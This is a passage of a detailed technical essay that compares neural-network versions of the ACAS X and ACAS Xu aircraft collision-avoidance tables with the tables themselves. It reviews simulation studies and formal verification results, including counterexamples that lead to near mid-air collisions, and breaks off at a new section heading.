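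In these simulations, a network could depart from the table without being more dangerous. The large network gave a different advisory at about 2 per cent of grid points and had no more NMACs than the table. But training a network on the table did not guarantee safety, since the first array was trained on the same kind of data with the same loss function and was clearly worse. Julian and colleagues give no agreement rates for the arrays, so we can't tell whether the first array differed from the table more often or just in more dangerous places. The folded tables suggest that where the differences occur matters a good deal.

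### Does a network interpolate better than the table?

Julian and colleagues argue that the networks got good results because a network's continuous function interpolates between grid points better than the table's nearest-point rule.

They illustrate this with two encounters in which the table allowed an NMAC and the network prevented it. In one, the network alerted seven seconds earlier. In the other, it selected a turn in the opposite direction.

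Julian and colleagues describe an encounter from the 2016 study in which an earlier alert changed the outcome. Both systems first ordered a left turn, but the network did so sooner because its alerting region extended slightly beyond the one that the nearest-point rule produced. The aircraft following the network had time to pass in front of the intruder, and a late change of advisory kept it from turning too far and into the intruder's path. The aircraft following the table turned too late to pass in front. The table then reversed the turn to take it behind the intruder, but by then the NMAC was unavoidable.

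The explanation is plausible for encounters like this one, especially since the researchers had already thinned the table by a factor of 180. But they chose the examples to show the network doing better, and there must also be encounters where it does worse. If the versions in the larger study were tested on the same encounters, all weighted equally, at least 374 of those encounters ended in an NMAC with the first array but not with the table.

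There is also evidence that interpolation does not fully explain the differences in NMACs. The first array was just as continuous in distance, angle and speed as the final one, but it had 25 per cent more NMACs than the original table. The 447 MB folded table still used the nearest grid point, yet it had fewer NMACs than the original table and nearly as few as the large network.

One difference between the studies weakly supports the authors' explanation. The large network takes the time to loss of vertical separation as an input, so it can interpolate between time values. The arrays lose this part of the benefit because each of their networks covers only one time value. The advantage over the table shrank from 18 per cent with the large network to about 1 per cent with the arrays, but the table, the encounters and the training also changed between the studies.

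A direct test would be to simulate the table itself with interpolated scores, but neither paper reports doing this. If the interpolated table had as few NMACs as the network, the interpolation rule would explain the improvement, and the same improvement would be possible without a network.

### Later comparisons

Only one later study compares NMAC probabilities for a network and a table in a similar way. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) examined VerticalCAS, the open-source vertical system, in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*. They calculated the probability of an NMAC from each starting situation by working backwards from the NMACs, much as dynamic programming does, instead of sampling encounters. In their model the aircraft responds to an advisory one second late, and during an alert it has a 20 per cent chance each second of accelerating the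 wrong way.

The network's probabilities were similar to the table's but slightly higher. Its probability was 4.73 per cent with both aircraft in level flight and 40 seconds until they lose horizontal separation. The highest probability for any starting situation 40 seconds out was 6.05 per cent. These numbers are much larger than those from 2018 because they describe the worst starting situations under a pessimistic model, whereas the 2018 figures are averages over many encounters.

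The network's slightly higher figures are not evidence that it is less safe, because Katz and colleagues calculated the figures for the network and the table differently. For the network, they calculated an upper limit on the NMAC probability. They divided the situations into small cells, assumed the most dangerous advisory the network could give in each cell, and made similar worst-case assumptions about where the aircraft would go next. For the table, they made an ordinary estimate, which may be too high or too low. An equally safe network would therefore tend to have a higher figure than the table.

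They also ran 1,000 random simulations from each of several starting points, but only with the network. Even if they had run the table too, the samples would have been too small for a close comparison. If the true probability is 4 per cent, 1,000 runs estimate it only to within about 1.2 percentage points, which is too imprecise to detect a 10 per cent difference between the systems, or 0.4 percentage points.

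For small drones, Irfan and colleagues cite the 2018 simulations as evidence that a network performs as well as a table, then use proof methods to study their own ACAS sXu networks. They mention that the table version of ACAS sXu had already been flight-tested and that similar tests of a network version were planned. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* uses simulation to search for encounters in which an sXu prototype has an NMAC, so its results show how the system can fail but not how often it would fail in normal traffic.

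Much of the later research turned to proofs because random encounters can miss rare failures. Bak and Tran used proof methods to find collisions that the public ACAS Xu networks do not prevent. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues took a different approach, requiring their system to give the table's advisory at every grid point. There is then no need to compare NMAC rates, as long as both systems use the nearest grid point.

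Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, do simulate encounters, with HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS running in a flight simulator. Their question is whether the test encounters resemble the conditions the system is meant for. For each variable, such as distance or speed, they compare the intended distribution P with the distribution Q in the test data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

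$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. Suppose 10 per cent of real encounters are head-on and 90 per cent are crossing, but the test set contains equal numbers of each. The divergence is then 0.37, using natural logarithms. Stefani and colleagues class this as poor and anything below 0.05 as excellent, though these limits are their own guidance and not a regulator's.

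A check like this would be useful for any new comparison of network and table, because a network could have fewer NMACs than the table in head-on encounters and more in crossing ones. The overall ratio would then depend on how many encounters of each type the test set contains. But the check covers one variable at a time, so a test set could pass for distance and for speed and still contain too few fast intruders at close range.

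## Is the table itself safe?

The table is not safe everywhere, judging by the development versions that researchers have checked. In some states, its advisory could lead to a near mid-air collision that another advisory would have avoided. A network that matched the table perfectly would give the same unsafe advisories.

The evidence concerns the vertical tables of ACAS Xa, while most of the networks imitate the horizontal tables of ACAS Xu. Apparently nobody has published an equally thorough check of the horizontal tables. But the designers made both kinds of table by the same method, so there is little reason to expect the horizontal ones to be free of such states.

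Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked a version of ACAS X called run 13 as part of the FAA's development programme (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015). They repeated the check with a more lenient test in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016).

### When an advisory is safe

Nobody can check every possible flight from every state in the table, so Jeannin and colleagues found a condition on the aircraft's current positions and speeds that rules out a later NMAC. They proved the condition correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Testing a state against the condition takes only simple arithmetic.

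Their model of flight is independent of the one that produced the table. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, had earlier calculated the probability of undesirable events with a decision model similar to the one behind ACAS X. Such an analysis shares many of the table's assumptions, so it could miss faults that those assumptions cause.

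In the model of Jeannin and colleagues, neither aircraft turns, and only the aircraft with ACAS X can change its vertical speed. Each vertical advisory limits that speed. "Climb 1,500" means climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and "do not climb" means flying level or descending. ACAS X's designers assume that the pilot responds within 5 seconds and then accelerates vertically at g/4 or more, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. When an advisory strengthens an earlier one, they assume a response within 3 seconds and an acceleration of at least g/3.

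An advisory is safe if following it for the rest of the encounter, in any way it permits, avoids an NMAC. For a climb advisory, the worst case is the pilot who does the least that it requires. Let v be the present climb rate, v_f the required one and a the minimum acceleration, and suppose the pilot responds immediately. The lowest height the aircraft can have after t seconds, measured from where it started, is

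$$z(t)=\begin{cases} vt+\dfrac{a t^2}{2} & \text{until } t=\dfrac{v_f-v}{a}\\[2mm] v_f\,t-\dfrac{(v_f-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards}\end{cases}$$

The advisory is safe if this lowest path is more than 100 feet above the intruder whenever the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. A descend advisory is safe if the highest path is more than 100 feet below the intruder whenever they are that close.

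A slow response makes the test harder to pass, because the pilot might do the wrong thing while reacting. A pilot who accelerates the wrong way at g/3 for 3 seconds moves only 48 feet but ends up with a vertical speed off by about 1,900 feet per minute. "Clear of conflict" passes if some other advisory will still be safe one second later, when the system can next issue one.

### An advisory that causes an NMAC

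In one of the run 13 encounters, two aircraft approach head-on, 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second. The intruder is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute). The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 33 feet per second (1,980 feet per minute), and the table gives "do not climb". If the pilot obeys at once with an acceleration of g/4, the aircraft levels off after about four seconds, having climbed 68 feet. The heights below, in feet, follow from these values and count from the altitude at which that aircraft started:

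| Time | Horizontal distance | Intruder | Aircraft if it flies on | Aircraft if it obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4,000 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 s | 2,000 | 350 | 330 | 68 |
| 17.5 s | 500 | 163 | 578 | 68 |
| 20 s | 0 | 100 | 660 | 68 |
| 22.5 s | 500 | 38 | 743 | 68 |

Without the advisory, the aircraft pass each other's altitude while they are still far apart horizontally, and are more than 400 feet apart vertically when they are close. With it, they stay within 100 feet of each other vertically for the whole five seconds in which they are close horizontally. ACAS X has then induced an NMAC, unless it strengthens or reverses the advisory in time. "Climb 1,500" would have been safe, because even at the lowest climb rate it permits, the aircraft would be 275 feet above the intruder after 17.5 seconds.

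### When a later advisory can still help

The ACAS X developers found this test too strict. To avoid disturbing pilots, the system often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if the danger grows. Many of the "unsafe" advisories that Jeannin and colleagues reported were mild first advisories of this kind, which the developers regarded as false alarms.

Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a weaker property. An advisory is safeable if it is safe, or if later advisories can still make the encounter safe. To test an advisory such as "do not descend", they calculate the lowest and highest paths the aircraft could be on when the pilot begins to follow a second advisory. They then try the strongest climb from the lowest path and the strongest descent from the highest. If either avoids an NMAC, the first advisory is safeable.

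Another run 13 encounter fails even this test. The aircraft are 1,500 feet apart horizontally and closing at 90 feet per second on slightly offset paths. The intruder is 300 feet higher and descending at 50 feet per second, while the aircraft with ACAS X is descending at 33. The table gives "maintain descent". The pilot begins to follow the first advisory after 5 seconds and the second after 7. The aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally from about 12.6 to 19.6 seconds.

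The strongest descent ACAS X can order is 2,500 feet per minute, or 42 feet per second. The intruder is descending faster than that, so if the second advisory is this descent, the vertical gap shrinks from about 133 feet to 75 while the aircraft are close. If the second advisory is the strongest climb instead, the aircraft is only about 78 feet above the intruder when the close period begins. Either way, an NMAC occurs. If the table had given "do not descend" at the start and then the strongest climb, the aircraft would have been about 180 feet above the intruder and moving away from it.

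### The check of run 13

Run 13 covers 648,591,384,375 combinations of relative altitude, the two vertical speeds, horizontal distance, closing speed, direction and previous advisory. Jeannin and colleagues tested them in about eight days on a cluster of ten computers. They call a state a counterexample if the table's advisory fails the test and another advisory passes. If every advisory fails, as when two aircraft are flying head-on at the same altitude and are too close to manoeuvre, the state is unresolvable and doesn't count against the table.

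In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues found that 15.2 billion states, or 2.3 per cent of the total, are counterexamples to the safe condition when the pilot responds after 3 seconds. The later paper reports between 14.8 and 15.5 billion counterexamples, depending on the delay and acceleration, but it limits this check to the roughly 196 billion states in which the previous advisory was clear of conflict. Nearly 8 per cent of those states are counterexamples.

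Far fewer states fail the safeable test. The table below gives the numbers in millions. Each column shows how long the pilot takes to begin following the first and the second advisory, and each row the largest vertical acceleration the pilot might use before responding:

| Acceleration before responding | 0 s and 1 s | 1 s and 2 s | 3 s and 5 s | 5 s and 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 266 | 100 | 39 | 32 |
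| g/6 | 310 | 117 | 101 | 165 |
| g/3 | 353 | 139 | 278 | 545 |
| g/2 | 399 | 164 | 669 | 899 |

The highest figure is only 0.14 per cent of the 648 billion states. As the pilot's delay grows, the count in the top row falls from 266 million to 32 million, while the number of unresolvable states rises from 11.0 to 11.6 billion. Some states probably drop out of the count because no advisory passes any more, so the fall doesn't mean that slow pilots are safer.

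In other counterexamples, the table alerts too late. In one from 2015, the aircraft are 150 feet apart horizontally, and the intruder is 1,000 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute. The table gives the advisory "clear of conflict". If the pilot starts climbing, then one second later an order to descend at 1,500 feet per minute cannot prevent an NMAC about half a minute after that. The same order given immediately would have prevented it.

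### What a counterexample proves

A counterexample shows that the table's advisory lacks a guarantee that another advisory has. The table's advisory may still be safe, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. An advisory passes the safeable test, for instance, only if one follow-up, chosen in advance, would work for every path the aircraft might take. In flight, ACAS X chooses the follow-up later, based on the path the aircraft took, so it can prevent a collision in some encounters that fail the test.

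An advisory that fails may also be justified. The table's advisories are based on many possible futures, weighted by probability, whereas the proofs assume an intruder that never changes its vertical speed. Suppose the intruder in the head-on encounter levels off after three seconds, at 525 feet. After 17.5 seconds, an aircraft that kept climbing would be 53 feet above it, which is an NMAC, while one that obeyed "do not climb" would be more than 450 feet below it. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that aircraft may be more likely to level off than to continue at a high vertical rate. The developers still treated the behaviour in that encounter as something to correct.

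Other simplifications could hide faults. The check assumes that the system has the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft. It also leaves out the online costs, which handle the ground, multiple intruders and coordination with another equipped aircraft. Finally, it covers only the stored states. The vertical logic interpolates the scores between those states, which can produce a new advisory, like the weak left turn in the earlier example. Finding no faults at the stored states would therefore not have proved the table safe between them.

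The counts, like the agreement rates over grid points, weight all states equally, so they don't give the probability of meeting a counterexample in flight.

### What the developers changed

The developers traced one "do not climb" counterexample, similar to the head-on encounter above, mainly to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would come close horizontally. They were improving that part of the system when Jeannin and colleagues published in 2015. They had also found the behaviour in the head-on encounter through their own simulations and were addressing it in a later revision. The researchers turned many other counterexamples into test encounters for the full system. The system issued further advisories that resolved many of the encounters that had failed only the safe condition.

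*Formally Verified Safe Vertical Maneuvers for Non-deterministic, Accelerating Aircraft Dynamics* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2017) later checked encounters in which both aircraft carry ACAS X and receive coordinated advisories. The researchers belonged to the team that had been responsible for independent verification of ACAS X since 2013. They tested 589,560 states of a prototype and found 29,295 safeable counterexamples. When they ran these through simulations of the full system, including all later advisories, 3,301 of them, or about one in nine, ended in an NMAC.

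In all 3,301 cases the aircraft were closing slowly, at 10 to 200 feet per second. At 100 feet per second, two aircraft can stay within 500 feet of each other for 10 seconds, and they need vertical separation for that whole time. Kouskoulas and colleagues concluded that the designers had made a wrong assumption about how long aircraft can remain close. The "do not climb" and "maintain descent" encounters from run 13 also involve slow closing speeds, which suggests that the fault was systematic.

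Kouskoulas and colleagues wrote that the developers were addressing the problem in the final system. They state in their abstract that they used the method to evaluate the final version, run 15, but the published counts are for the prototype. No later check of the tables seems to be public, so it is unclear how many counterexamples remain. Some probably do, because the team stopped trying to prove the whole system safe once it was clear that certain counterexamples would stay.

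### An intruder that manoeuvres

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, drop the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They treat the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. An advisory passes if the pilot who receives it has a strategy that avoids an NMAC whatever the other pilot does, within set limits. Kouskoulas and colleagues had also allowed the intruder to manoeuvre, but their method works only if the sequence of manoeuvres is known in advance.

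If the intruder can accelerate vertically by up to c, the pilot can compensate by accelerating at a + c instead of a. The vertical gap then grows at least as fast as with an intruder that flies straight, so the same safe regions still apply. But the aircraft must be able to accelerate that hard. If its limit is g/2 and the advisory calls for g/4, the guarantee for a single advisory covers intruders that accelerate by up to g/4. The proof for safeable advisories needs a larger reserve, and with the same numbers it covers only intruders that accelerate by less than g/8. It also requires the pilot to accelerate harder than the g/4 that ACAS X's designers assume.

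For an intruder that manoeuvres horizontally, an advisory must be safe at every closing speed from zero up to a maximum. That includes the slow encounters in which the ACAS X prototype failed. Cleaveland and colleagues proved this only for advisories that are safe without a follow-up and intruders that don't turn back. They did not check any ACAS X table against the new conditions.

### What a copy keeps

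An exact copy of run 13 would have had all of its counterexamples. In the head-on encounter, a network that gave "climb 1,500" would have been safer than the table if the intruder kept descending, but that advisory would have counted as an error in the agreement rate, and further training would have tended to remove it. A network matched to run 13 would also have needed retraining to benefit from the developers' later correction to the table.

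Developers still have a good reason to copy the table, because people have spent years looking for its faults. They have simulated it, compared it with proved safe regions and run the worst cases through the full system. This work missed problems for a long time. According to Kouskoulas and colleagues, comparison with the safe regions exposed hundreds of millions of unsafe conditions in early versions that standard simulation and testing had not identified. But the results apply to the advisories that the table gives in particular states. They can also apply to a network that gives the same advisories in those states, provided that the rest of the system uses its output in the same way. The network's developers have to supply new evidence wherever it gives a different advisory.

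A network is also unlikely to correct the table's faults by accident. It tends to differ from the table where the top two scores are nearly tied, but the table can score a wrong choice well above the others. In the "do not climb" counterexample that the developers traced, the table had the timing of the encounter wrong, and a network trained on its scores would learn the same error.

Jeannin and colleagues discussed with the developers three ways to correct such faults. The dynamic programming could give a prohibitive score to advisories outside the safe regions, which would correct the table before any network learned from it. A final check could replace an unsafe advisory with a safe one, or an online cost could steer the system away from unsafe advisories. These last two act on the scores or the chosen advisory, so in principle they would also work with a network. The safe regions don't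 depend on any version of the table, so researchers can test a network's advisories against them directly.

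## What have proofs about the networks shown?

Proofs have shown that the public ACAS Xu networks can steer an aircraft into a near mid-air collision (NMAC). They have also shown that some simpler networks cannot, as long as both aircraft keep to certain speeds and manoeuvres. They have not shown that a network is less safe than its table, because the researchers did not run the same tests on the tables.

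Unlike a simulation, a proof covers every situation in a given range, including those between grid points. Some proofs concern single decisions, and others cover the closed loop of the network and the moving aircraft.

### Ten properties of single decisions

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that searches a network for an input that violates a stated property. Each hidden unit in a network either passes on the sum of its inputs or replaces it with zero. For any one combination of these outcomes, the network reduces to linear equations that a standard method can solve. But each public ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, and so 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex first allows values that don't fit the units' rule, then corrects them one by one. It splits the problem into two cases for a unit only when repeated corrections fail, which rules out most combinations without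 examining them. If the program finishes without finding a violation, none exists, unless rounding errors in its arithmetic affected the result.

The researchers tested ten properties, some on nearly all of the 45 networks and some on only one:

| | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for clear of conflict stays within a fixed limit | held in 41 networks, unfinished in 4 |
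| 2 | In the same situation, clear of conflict is never the worst advisory | held in 1, failed in 35 |
| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is not clear of conflict | held in 42 |
| 4 | If the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows, the advisory is not clear of conflict | held in 42 |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right | held in 1 |
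| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is clear of conflict | held in 1 |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | unfinished |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the advisory is weak left or clear of conflict | failed in 1 |
| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advisory is strong left even after weak right | held in 1 |
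| 10 | As property 6, for another network and other speeds | held in 1 |

Katz and colleagues accepted the failures of property 2 because the networks tend strongly to repeat the previous advisory. Property 8 revealed a real fault. The network disagreed with the table at the input that Reluplex found, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. This compares the network directly with the table, but only for one decision. Boniol and colleagues later also found properties that hold for networks but not for the tables they examined.

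Even a network with all ten properties could let its aircraft fly into an intruder. Property 3 covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with the aircraft closing at more than 1,900 feet per second. The two aircraft will be within 500 feet of each other in less than 0.7 seconds, during which a strong turn moves the aircraft less than 15 feet sideways. If they are at the same altitude, an NMAC is certain whatever the network outputs. Property 5 covers intruders 250 to 400 feet away at the same altitude, when the NMAC has already happened and only much earlier decisions could have prevented it.

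The ten properties have nevertheless become a standard test for verification programs, and the field's annual competition still used them in 2026. The competition's results mainly show how fast the programs are.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove that the public ACAS Xu networks avoid every NMAC in closed loop. They covered every speed the networks were trained for, 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the aircraft and 0 to 1,200 for the intruder. They assumed, in the networks' favour, that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. Any NMAC they found therefore cannot be the result of sensor noise, a slow pilot or a sudden manoeuvre.

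Their method works backwards:

1. Before the network runs, software rounds the positions to steps of 500 feet, the speeds to steps of 100 feet per second and the headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. The network then has a limited number of possible inputs, and a computer can simply run it on each one.
2. The researchers divide all possible NMACs into 1,267,200 groups, according to the aircraft's relative position, heading and speeds, the previous advisory, and whether the two are already at the same altitude or still approaching it.
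3. For each group, the program calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
4. It runs the network on the rounded states in that earlier region and discards those in which the network would have given a different advisory.
5. It repeats the last two steps, going back another second each time. If no states remain, the NMACs in that group cannot happen. If the search gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete flight that ends in an NMAC.
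6. The researchers replay that flight without rounding. If the NMAC disappears, they make the rounding finer and search again.

The search usually found an NMAC in the original, unrounded system within a minute. Anyone can confirm such a result by simulating the flight, without trusting the method that found it.

### What the collisions look like

In one of these encounters, an intruder flying at 1,100 feet per second approaches the aircraft from behind. The aircraft is flying at 114 feet per second, already clear of the intruder's path and moving away from it. From the published starting values, the two would pass about 4,250 feet apart if the aircraft flew straight. But when the intruder is 54,500 feet away, the network issues a weak right turn command. It keeps the aircraft turning right for the next 54 seconds, through almost 90 degrees and back into the intruder's path, until the two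 are 254 feet apart, which is an induced NMAC.

In another encounter, the aircraft flies at 140 feet per second and an intruder approaches from the front left at 1,113 feet per second. The network orders a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the two aircraft still have a near mid-air collision 56 seconds later. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range might solve the problem, but it may not be necessary. With the same starting values, a continuous strong right turn from when the intruder came into range would have kept the aircraft more than 2,500 feet from the intruder's path.

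Both encounters involve very unequal speeds. An intruder at 1,100 feet per second is flying at about the speed of sound, and 114 feet per second is only 68 knots. A third collision involves more ordinary speeds, 111 feet per second for the aircraft and 390 for the intruder. Shortly before the collision, the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and its bearing jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input scale, and the network's advisory switches from weak left to strong right. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision. A table can avoid the problem by storing the same scores at both ends of the scale, so this collision is the most likely to be specific to the network.

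Bak and Tran also tested how many such collisions random simulation would find. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, the size of the smaller study by Julian and colleagues, and drew speeds and directions evenly from their full ranges. Batches averaged 17 NMACs when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but 0.07, or about seven in 150 million encounters, when the aircraft were still approaching the same altitude. The second average is lower because the aircraft must also be close horizontally at the moment they lose vertical separation.

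The simulated NMACs at the same altitude involved slow aircraft and fast intruders, averaging 133 and 998 feet per second. (The paper's text describes the intruders as the slower ones, but its figures are clear.) In these NMACs, no intruder flew slower than 928 feet per second, so the 150 million simulated encounters produced no collision like the one at 390 feet per second. The backward search is much better than simulation at finding rare failures, but neither method shows how often they would happen in real traffic, where some speeds and directions are far more common than others.

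Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system avoids all NMACs when the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, whatever the intruder's speed. The proof required finer rounding and took 32 minutes. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found another NMAC in the original system. It was marginal, as the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart when they lost vertical separation.

The proof applies only if the software rounds the inputs, and it checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,000 feet per second are within 500 feet of each other for half a second, so an NMAC could begin and end between checks. Bak and Tran say their method could be extended to cover the time in between.

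Their model also seems to contain only the networks, without the online costs or the penalty on clear of conflict that ordinary code adds afterwards. The complete system might avoid some of these collisions. But the penalty would not have helped in the encounter with the intruder from behind, because it discourages the system from ending an alert, and in that encounter the alert never ended.

### Proofs that succeed under narrower conditions

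Julian and Kochenderfer worked forwards from the start of an encounter. They divided the possible situations into small cells and used a verification program to find every advisory a network could give in each cell. They assumed that the aircraft could receive any of those advisories at any point in the cell, and calculated which cells it could reach a second later. They repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing.

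If no reachable cell contains an NMAC, the system is safe under the assumptions. A reachable cell that does contain one does not prove the system unsafe, because the method overestimates where the aircraft can go and the NMAC may not be real.

The VerticalCAS networks passed for an intruder in level flight. If pilots accelerate exactly as the model expects, the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically when they first come close horizontally. If the acceleration differs from this by up to 5 feet per second squared, the gap is still at least 101 feet, just above the 100-foot limit. That range includes the g/4 acceleration that the designers of ACAS X assume for a first advisory.

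The proof failed when pilots responded three seconds late. If the intruder is just above, the network may order a descent while the pilot is still obeying an earlier order to climb. The aircraft then climbs through the intruder's altitude, the network reverses its advisory, and the pilot is again following the previous one. The proof succeeded when Julian and Kochenderfer added an online cost that blocks a second reversal.

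For HorizontalCAS, the researchers fixed the aircraft's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. The networks kept the two at least 1,046 feet apart, provided that the aircraft turned exactly as ordered and the intruder flew straight. The proof failed if the turn rates varied even slightly, if the measured positions were wrong by up to 5 per cent, or if both aircraft flew at the same speed. With position errors, many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the method could not rule out a series of reversals that ended in a near mid-air collision. To allow for variations of 0.2 degrees per second in the turn rates, the researchers calculated a new table with a lower penalty for alerting and trained new networks on it, which alerted more often.

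None of this required close agreement with the table. The VerticalCAS networks gave the table's advisory 94.9 per cent of the time. The figure for HorizontalCAS was 97.9 per cent, but it may not apply to the networks in the proof, which took their inputs in different coordinates. When a proof failed, the remedies that worked were an online cost and a more cautious table, not closer agreement with the original table.

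A proof for one pair of speeds is weak evidence about the rest of the range. Bak and Tran ran their backward search on the public ACAS Xu networks at the same 200 and 185 feet per second, and the rounded system passed in about a minute, but these networks cause collisions at other speeds.

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, tested an ACAS Xu controller with 45 networks, also at fixed speeds of 700 feet per second for the aircraft and 600 for the intruder. Both fly at the same altitude, and the intruder appears 8,000 feet away and flies straight. The researchers tracked the distance continuously instead of checking it once a second. After 12 days of computing, they had proved the system safe for 90.3 per cent of the possible starting states, but for only about 75 per cent of those where the intruder came from the front left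 or front right.

The remaining 9.7 per cent are unproved but not necessarily unsafe. The method of Clavière and colleagues also overestimates where the aircraft can go, so many of these encounters may end safely. In others, no advisory could prevent an NMAC. For example, if the intruder appears directly ahead, flying the opposite way, even a strong turn, which the model applies one second after the measurement, leaves the aircraft only about 485 feet apart at their closest. The table has the same five advisories, so it could not prevent that NMAC either.

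### Checking networks against safe regions

Researchers can also connect a network's decisions with collisions by using the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues worked out for vertical advisories. The proofs for those regions already account for how the aircraft move, so researchers can check the network's advisories one at a time without following each flight to its end.

In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied the more lenient "safeable" test, which an advisory passes if later advisories can still make the encounter safe. They looked for cases in which a VerticalCAS network gives an advisory that fails the test although another would pass.

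The researchers had to make the test stricter in two ways. Reluplex can handle only straight boundaries, so they replaced the regions' curved edges with straight lines that enlarge the unsafe side. The networks also do not receive the horizontal closing speed, so the researchers assumed the worst case, in which the aircraft come close horizontally and stay close indefinitely.

Reluplex found a counterexample in 3,957 of 42,032 searches, or 9.4 per cent. In about two-thirds of these counterexamples, the failing advisory was "clear of conflict". The researchers examined one such case and concluded that a collision was imminent and the advisory was unsafe. They proposed changing both the network and the policy it was trained on, so they evidently thought the policy might also be at fault.

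Many other counterexamples lie on the border between an order to climb and an order to descend. At some points on that border, climbing is unsafeable on one side, descending is unsafeable on the other, and no other advisory is better. A network passes there only if it switches from one to the other at exactly the right point. Julian and colleagues call this requirement too strict and suggest leaving out situations where only one advisory is safeable.

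The table would probably fail this requirement too, though the researchers did not check it. With the nearest-point rule, the table changes its advisory halfway between two grid points, which will rarely be the exact switching point.

The 9.4 per cent is also not comparable with the earlier result for the run 13 table of ACAS Xa, where at most 0.14 per cent of states failed the safeable test. Each search behind the 9.4 per cent covered a small region and counted as a failure if any point in it failed. The searches also covered only the parts of the range where the advisory in question is not safeable, so they concentrated on the difficult cases.

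In 2024, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer introduced a method that handles the curved boundaries exactly and lists every region where a network fails (*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*). They checked eight VerticalCAS networks for intruders in level flight, starting from states that are still safe according to the proofs of Jeannin and colleagues. They ignored clear-of-conflict advisories.

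The two networks for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed. The other six each failed in 5,259 to 49,428 regions. In one example, the previous advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advises a descent, and an avoidable NMAC follows six seconds later. When Teuber and colleagues allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they also found counterexamples for the two networks that had passed. They do not report a test of the VerticalCAS table in their main results.

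These failures don't contradict the successful VerticalCAS proof by Julian and Kochenderfer, which also concerns intruders in level flight, because the networks are different. Those in the successful proof have five hidden layers of 25 units, while those that Teuber and colleagues checked have six layers of 45.

The tests also cover different situations, so a network could pass one and fail the other. Julian and Kochenderfer considered only situations that an aircraft can reach while following the network's advisories from the start of an encounter. Teuber and colleagues considered every state that counts as safe, including some that the network's earlier advisories might never lead to. They allowed vertical speeds of up to 6,000 feet per minute, compared with 2,500 in the successful proof.

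### Testing the table in the same way

If the ACAS Xu table, like the network, turns the aircraft back into the path of the intruder approaching from behind, the network is unsafe in that encounter but no less safe than the table. The table could well do this, since the vertical tables are known to contain advisories that lead to near mid-air collisions (NMACs).

Such a turn might even rate better than "clear of conflict" under the table's own model. In HorizontalCAS, "clear of conflict" leaves the aircraft free to turn either way at up to 1.5 degrees per second, whereas Bak and Tran assume that it flies straight. At the start of that encounter, the aircraft is only about 2,200 feet from the intruder's path, so a model that allows for these unordered turns could rate "clear of conflict" as riskier than ordering a turn. That would not make turning towards the intruder's path the right choice.

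The backward search would work just as well with a table, because it needs only the advisory for each rounded state, which a table lookup can supply. Bak and Tran note that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table. To run the search on a table for ACAS Xu, researchers would need the table used to train the public networks. They can generate the table for HorizontalCAS or VerticalCAS in a few minutes with open-source code.

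The forward method would also need only a small change. Researchers could list the table's advisories at the grid points that apply in each cell, instead of using a verification program to find which advisories a network can give there. They would have to use the same cells and assumptions about turns, delays and sensor errors for both systems. The 2021 comparison of NMAC probabilities for VerticalCAS did not do this.

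The quickest test would be to rerun the network's known collisions with the table in control. This would show which collisions only the network has, but not which system is safer overall. Suppose the network and the table each have 1,000 NMACs in a million equally likely encounters, 600 of them in the same encounters. Someone who reruns only the network's 1,000 will find that the table avoids 400 of them, and may conclude that the table is safer. Rerunning only the table's 1,000 would make the network look safer by the same amount. A fair comparison therefore requires searching for both systems' collisions.

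## Which disagreements can do harm?

A disagreement between the network and the table does harm only if an aircraft encounters it in flight and the network's advisory makes a near mid-air collision (NMAC) more likely than the table's would have. The performance difference lemma accounts for both conditions in one equation. It comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn to make sequences of decisions.

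### Handing over to the table

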